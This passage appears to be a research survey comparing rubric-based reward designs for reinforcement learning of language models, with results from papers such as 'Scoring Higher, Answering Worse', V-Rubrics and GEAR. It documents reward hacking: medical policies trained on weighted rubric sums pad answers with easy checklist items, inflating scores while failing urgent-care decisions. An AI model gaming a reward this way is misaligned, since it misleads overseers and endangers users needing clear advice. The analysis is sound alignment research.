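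*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar decline to the weighted sum. Its medical policies were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on RubricHub's criteria with a small ByteDance model as the judge. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness uses a separate set of physician-agreed criteria to check whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

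Training with the weighted sum raised the smaller policy's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion was that the advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the reader.

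When the reward is a sum over criteria, each criterion adds a fixed amount however hard it is to meet. A reminder to stay hydrated can add as much as a correct decision about urgency and is much easier to write. Edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts showed that this incentive exists before any training. Adding a term from the checklist without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

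### Groups of criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives a group's points only if the response meets all of its criteria. If criterion $i$ belongs to group $k$, the group has weight $W_k$, and the policy meets each criterion $j$ independently with probability $p_j$, then the payment for improving on criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

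where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of equal weight in three groups of three. One group contains a hard criterion, correct emergency advice, which the policy meets 5% of the time, and two easy ones, which it meets 90% of the time:

| Criterion | Rate under a sum | Rate in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency advice | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Each easy criterion | 0.11 | 0.015 |

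Grouping more than doubles the reward for learning the hard criterion and nearly eliminates the reward for improving on the easy ones. But if the group contained a second, equally hard criterion, learning each hard criterion would earn only 0.015, and the policy would have little incentive to learn either. The method therefore depends on how the criteria are grouped.

ProRubric also ends each group's description with a failure clause, which states what would make an answer fail the whole group. For a question about pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The first covers recognising an emergency, and an answer fails it by presenting the situation as non-urgent. A language model writes the groups once, before training. The judge then reads each group's description and gives the answer a single verdict for that group.

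The researchers compared ProRubric with several other ways of using the same rubrics. The results are averages over three training runs of the smaller policy:

| Reward | Verdicts per response | Grades per verdict | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | one per criterion | 2 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 2 to 5 | 2 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
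| ProRubric | 2 to 5 | 2 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with four grades | 2 to 5 | 4 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 1 | 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The number of grade levels made almost no difference here. Giving each group one of four grades worked as well as pass or fail, and so did a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the original checklist, so the researchers do not claim that strict conjunction is the best rule. Only the reward that scored every criterion separately and added up the verdicts did much worse.

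The number of verdicts also affected learning. With a single pass/fail verdict, all responses received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups, and coverage was lower than with several verdicts. A single rating from 1 to 10 did not have this drawback.

Failure clauses contributed little in training. Without them, appropriateness was 34.5, a difference of 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. They had a clearer effect on the edited answers, where recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric and not at all under the sum. Deleting the most important advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

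### Length, weights and the KL penalty

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests whether simpler changes to the weighted sum would prevent the decline. One run tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed duplicates and formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. However, the change was modest. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with about 38% of the positive weight, so the policy could still earn plenty of easy points from the other criteria.

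Halving the maximum length of a response shortened answers by 42%, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause. Yet these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the runs with a KL penalty suggest that length matters:

| Reward | KL penalty $\beta$ | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
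| Weighted sum | 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum | 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric | 0 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric | 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric | 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

In this table, every run with answers under 5,000 characters scored at least 48 on appropriateness, and no run with longer answers scored above 37. The paper says the strong penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. That is nearly true of the weighted sum, which kept a third of its coverage gain at $\beta = 0.04$. ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 is a better compromise because it kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost only six points of appropriateness.

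### Vetoes and prerequisites

Letting one criterion cancel the rest can also stop easy criteria from compensating for a serious fault. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a veto to train an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Half of the reward depended on the final answer and half on a weighted sum of criteria. Some criteria described pitfalls, such as a common hallucination. If the judge found one of these pitfalls in a response, the response lost its credit for both the answer and the rubric.

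The policy averaged 66.25 across four general and academic scores when trained on the final answer alone, and 67.74 with the rubric added. A version that gave each criterion its own advantage, and applied it only to the part of the response leading up to the relevant sentence, reached 68.04. None of the reported comparisons removes the veto, so the veto may have contributed nothing to these gains. The training runs also used a single seed, and batch sizes differed between the runs with and without rubrics.

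When a pitfall acts as a veto, one false alarm from the judge removes all of a response's credit. If a rubric has three pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, 14% of faultless responses get no credit. Tian and colleagues guard against a related problem by ignoring pitfall verdicts when the call to the judge fails.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a gentler method for criteria that depend on one another. In their method, GEAR, a graph records which criteria are prerequisites for others. The judge gives each criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and GEAR lowers it if the prerequisites are doubtful:

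$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product runs over the prerequisites of criterion $i$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains when prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when criterion $i$ applies only if prerequisite $j$ holds. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer applies only if the response gives medical advice.

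Suppose an answer explains how to monitor a side effect but probably names the wrong one. If the judge scores the explanation 0.9 and the side effect 0.1, and the link between them is strong, the explanation counts as 0.25. If the judge is undecided and scores the side effect 0.5, the explanation counts as 0.54. A hard gate would give the explanation either full credit or none.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The scores are averages over the benchmarks and three seeds:

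| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

GEAR also reduced the credit that passes through failed prerequisites by 96.5%, but its formula is designed to do this, so the benchmark scores are better evidence that the method helps.

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum, which seems to conflict with ProRubric's success. One difference is that a hard gate applies a formula to separate verdicts, so one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels credit that the response deserved. ProRubric's judge reads the whole group before giving a verdict and can disregard a trivial omission. The measures also differ, since HealthBench and WritingBench use their own rubrics and measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness.

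### Incomplete rubrics or additive sums

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the decline in quality by what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the sum. The second paper contains a test of both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness for the smaller policy:

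| Reward | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Filling the gap in the rubric recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum, and replacing the sum recovered nearly 11. Doing both recovered 17 or 18, almost as much as the two gains combined, so each explanation seems to account for a different part of the loss. Coverage did not fall. However, the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test, so the test favours the incomplete-rubric explanation.

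A judge that gives one overall rating can apply standards that the rubric doesn't mention. Adding a needless test to an answer lowered the overall rating by the equivalent of 4.5 points, although the rubrics rarely mention such tests. Failure clauses also add content to the rubric. The success of both methods is therefore partly evidence that the original rubrics were incomplete, which complicates the case against the sum.

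The fairest test of the sum grouped the criteria without rewording them, and it recovered 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6 between runs. But grouping also changed the judge's task, because the judge decided whether each group held as a whole. A cleaner experiment would collect a verdict on every criterion and vary only the formula that combines the verdicts.

Training on a weighted sum doesn't always cause a collapse, either. The researchers found that it lowered scores on a general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four subjects. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little.

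ProRubric did not solve the problem in medicine. The policy trained with it scores 36.8 on appropriateness, still 17 points below the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and unrequested material still raises the reward. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

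A model can reach high coverage without its responses becoming less appropriate. The researchers also trained the same four-billion-parameter model to imitate responses released with RubricHub, each with the highest rubric score among six candidates. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage. Stronger models may have written those responses, which would explain part of the result. Choosing the best of six finished answers also gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of reinforcement learning steps do.
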